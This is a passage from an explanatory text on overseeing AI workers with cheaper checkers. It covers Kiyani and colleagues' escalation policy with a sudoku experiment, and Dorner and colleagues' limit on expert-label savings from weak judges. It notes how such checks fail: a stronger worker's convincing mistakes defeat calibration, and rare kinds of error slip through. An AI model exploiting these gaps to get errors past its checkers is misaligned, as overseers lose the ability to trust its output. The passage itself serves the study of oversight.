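The model is more useful for comparing ways to set up a check than for predicting how often a check will succeed. Engels and colleagues recommend tasks that favour the checker from the start and where extra ability helps the checker more than the worker.

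### Sending uncertain cases to a better checker

A weak checker can also decide which cases need a better one. The policy of Kiyani and colleagues, which accepts work with a high score, rejects work with a low one and escalates the rest, follows from comparing three costs. Let w be the probability, according to the cheap check, that the work is right. If an expensive check costs 1, accepting wrong work costs a, and rejecting right work costs b, the expected costs are:

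- 1 for escalating;
- a(1 − w) for accepting;
- b·w for rejecting.

Accepting is better than escalating when w is above 1 − 1/a, and rejecting is better than escalating when w is below 1/b. With a = 10 and b = 4, these are the 90% and 25% thresholds used earlier. If both kinds of mistake are only 1.5 times as bad as having to escalate, escalating is never the best choice.

These thresholds assume that the cheap check is calibrated, so that 90% of the answers it scores at 90% are right. That can fail when the worker changes. If a stronger worker's mistakes look more convincing, perhaps only 80% of its answers with that score are right. Accepting such an answer then has an expected cost of 2, twice the cost of escalating it.

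Kiyani and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that does not rely on calibration. The user limits the share of wrong work the algorithm may accept and the share of right work it may reject, and the algorithm adjusts its thresholds after each verdict from the stronger check. It also sends a few high-scoring and low-scoring cases to that check at random. Without these random checks, it would get no feedback on wrong answers it had accepted because of their high scores.

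They tested this on single steps in four-by-four sudokus. GPT-4o-mini proposed one digit at a time, a DeepSeek model scored each digit, and the expensive check compared digits with the solved puzzle.

| Limit on each kind of error | Puzzles solved | Expensive checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive check on every step | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
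| 30% | 34.5% | 0.68 |
| Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 |

With a limit of 1%, the algorithm used 46% fewer strong checks and solved almost as many puzzles. It saved less on the hardest mathematics problems, where it reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8 when it checked everything. The weak check's average score was 0.57 higher for right answers than for wrong ones on easy problems but only 0.37 higher on the hardest, so more of the hardest cases fell between the thresholds.

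As the skill gap grows, the scores may become less decisive, and the policy then escalates nearly everything, which is safe but saves little. A first check that becomes confidently wrong is more dangerous. The random checks will eventually reveal this, but the limits apply to the average over all cases, so the policy could still accept most mistakes of one rare kind. In both experiments, the second check had access to the right answer. Escalation helps much less if nobody available is better than the worker.

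### How many expert labels a weak judge can save

Sometimes the aim is to measure how often a worker is right, rather than to catch each mistake. Experts can mark a sample of the answers while a cheap judge marks all of them. The expert labels show how often the judge is wrong, so its total can be corrected. In 2024, Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, this method can at best halve the number of expert labels needed.

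If a judge can give unlimited verdicts, the share of expert labels saved is ρ², the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Suppose the worker and the judge are each right 90% of the time. In the best case, out of every 100 answers, the judge flags all ten wrong ones and ten of the right ones. Then ρ² is 0.44, and an estimate that would have needed 1,000 expert labels needs about 556. As their shared accuracy rises above 90%, the best possible saving approaches half but never exceeds it.

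Ordinary judges save fewer labels. The checker from the earlier examples, which catches 60% of wrong answers and flags 10% of right ones, would save 25% of the labels when the worker is right 80% of the time. It would save only 5% when the worker is right 98% of the time, because most of the answers it flags in that case are right.
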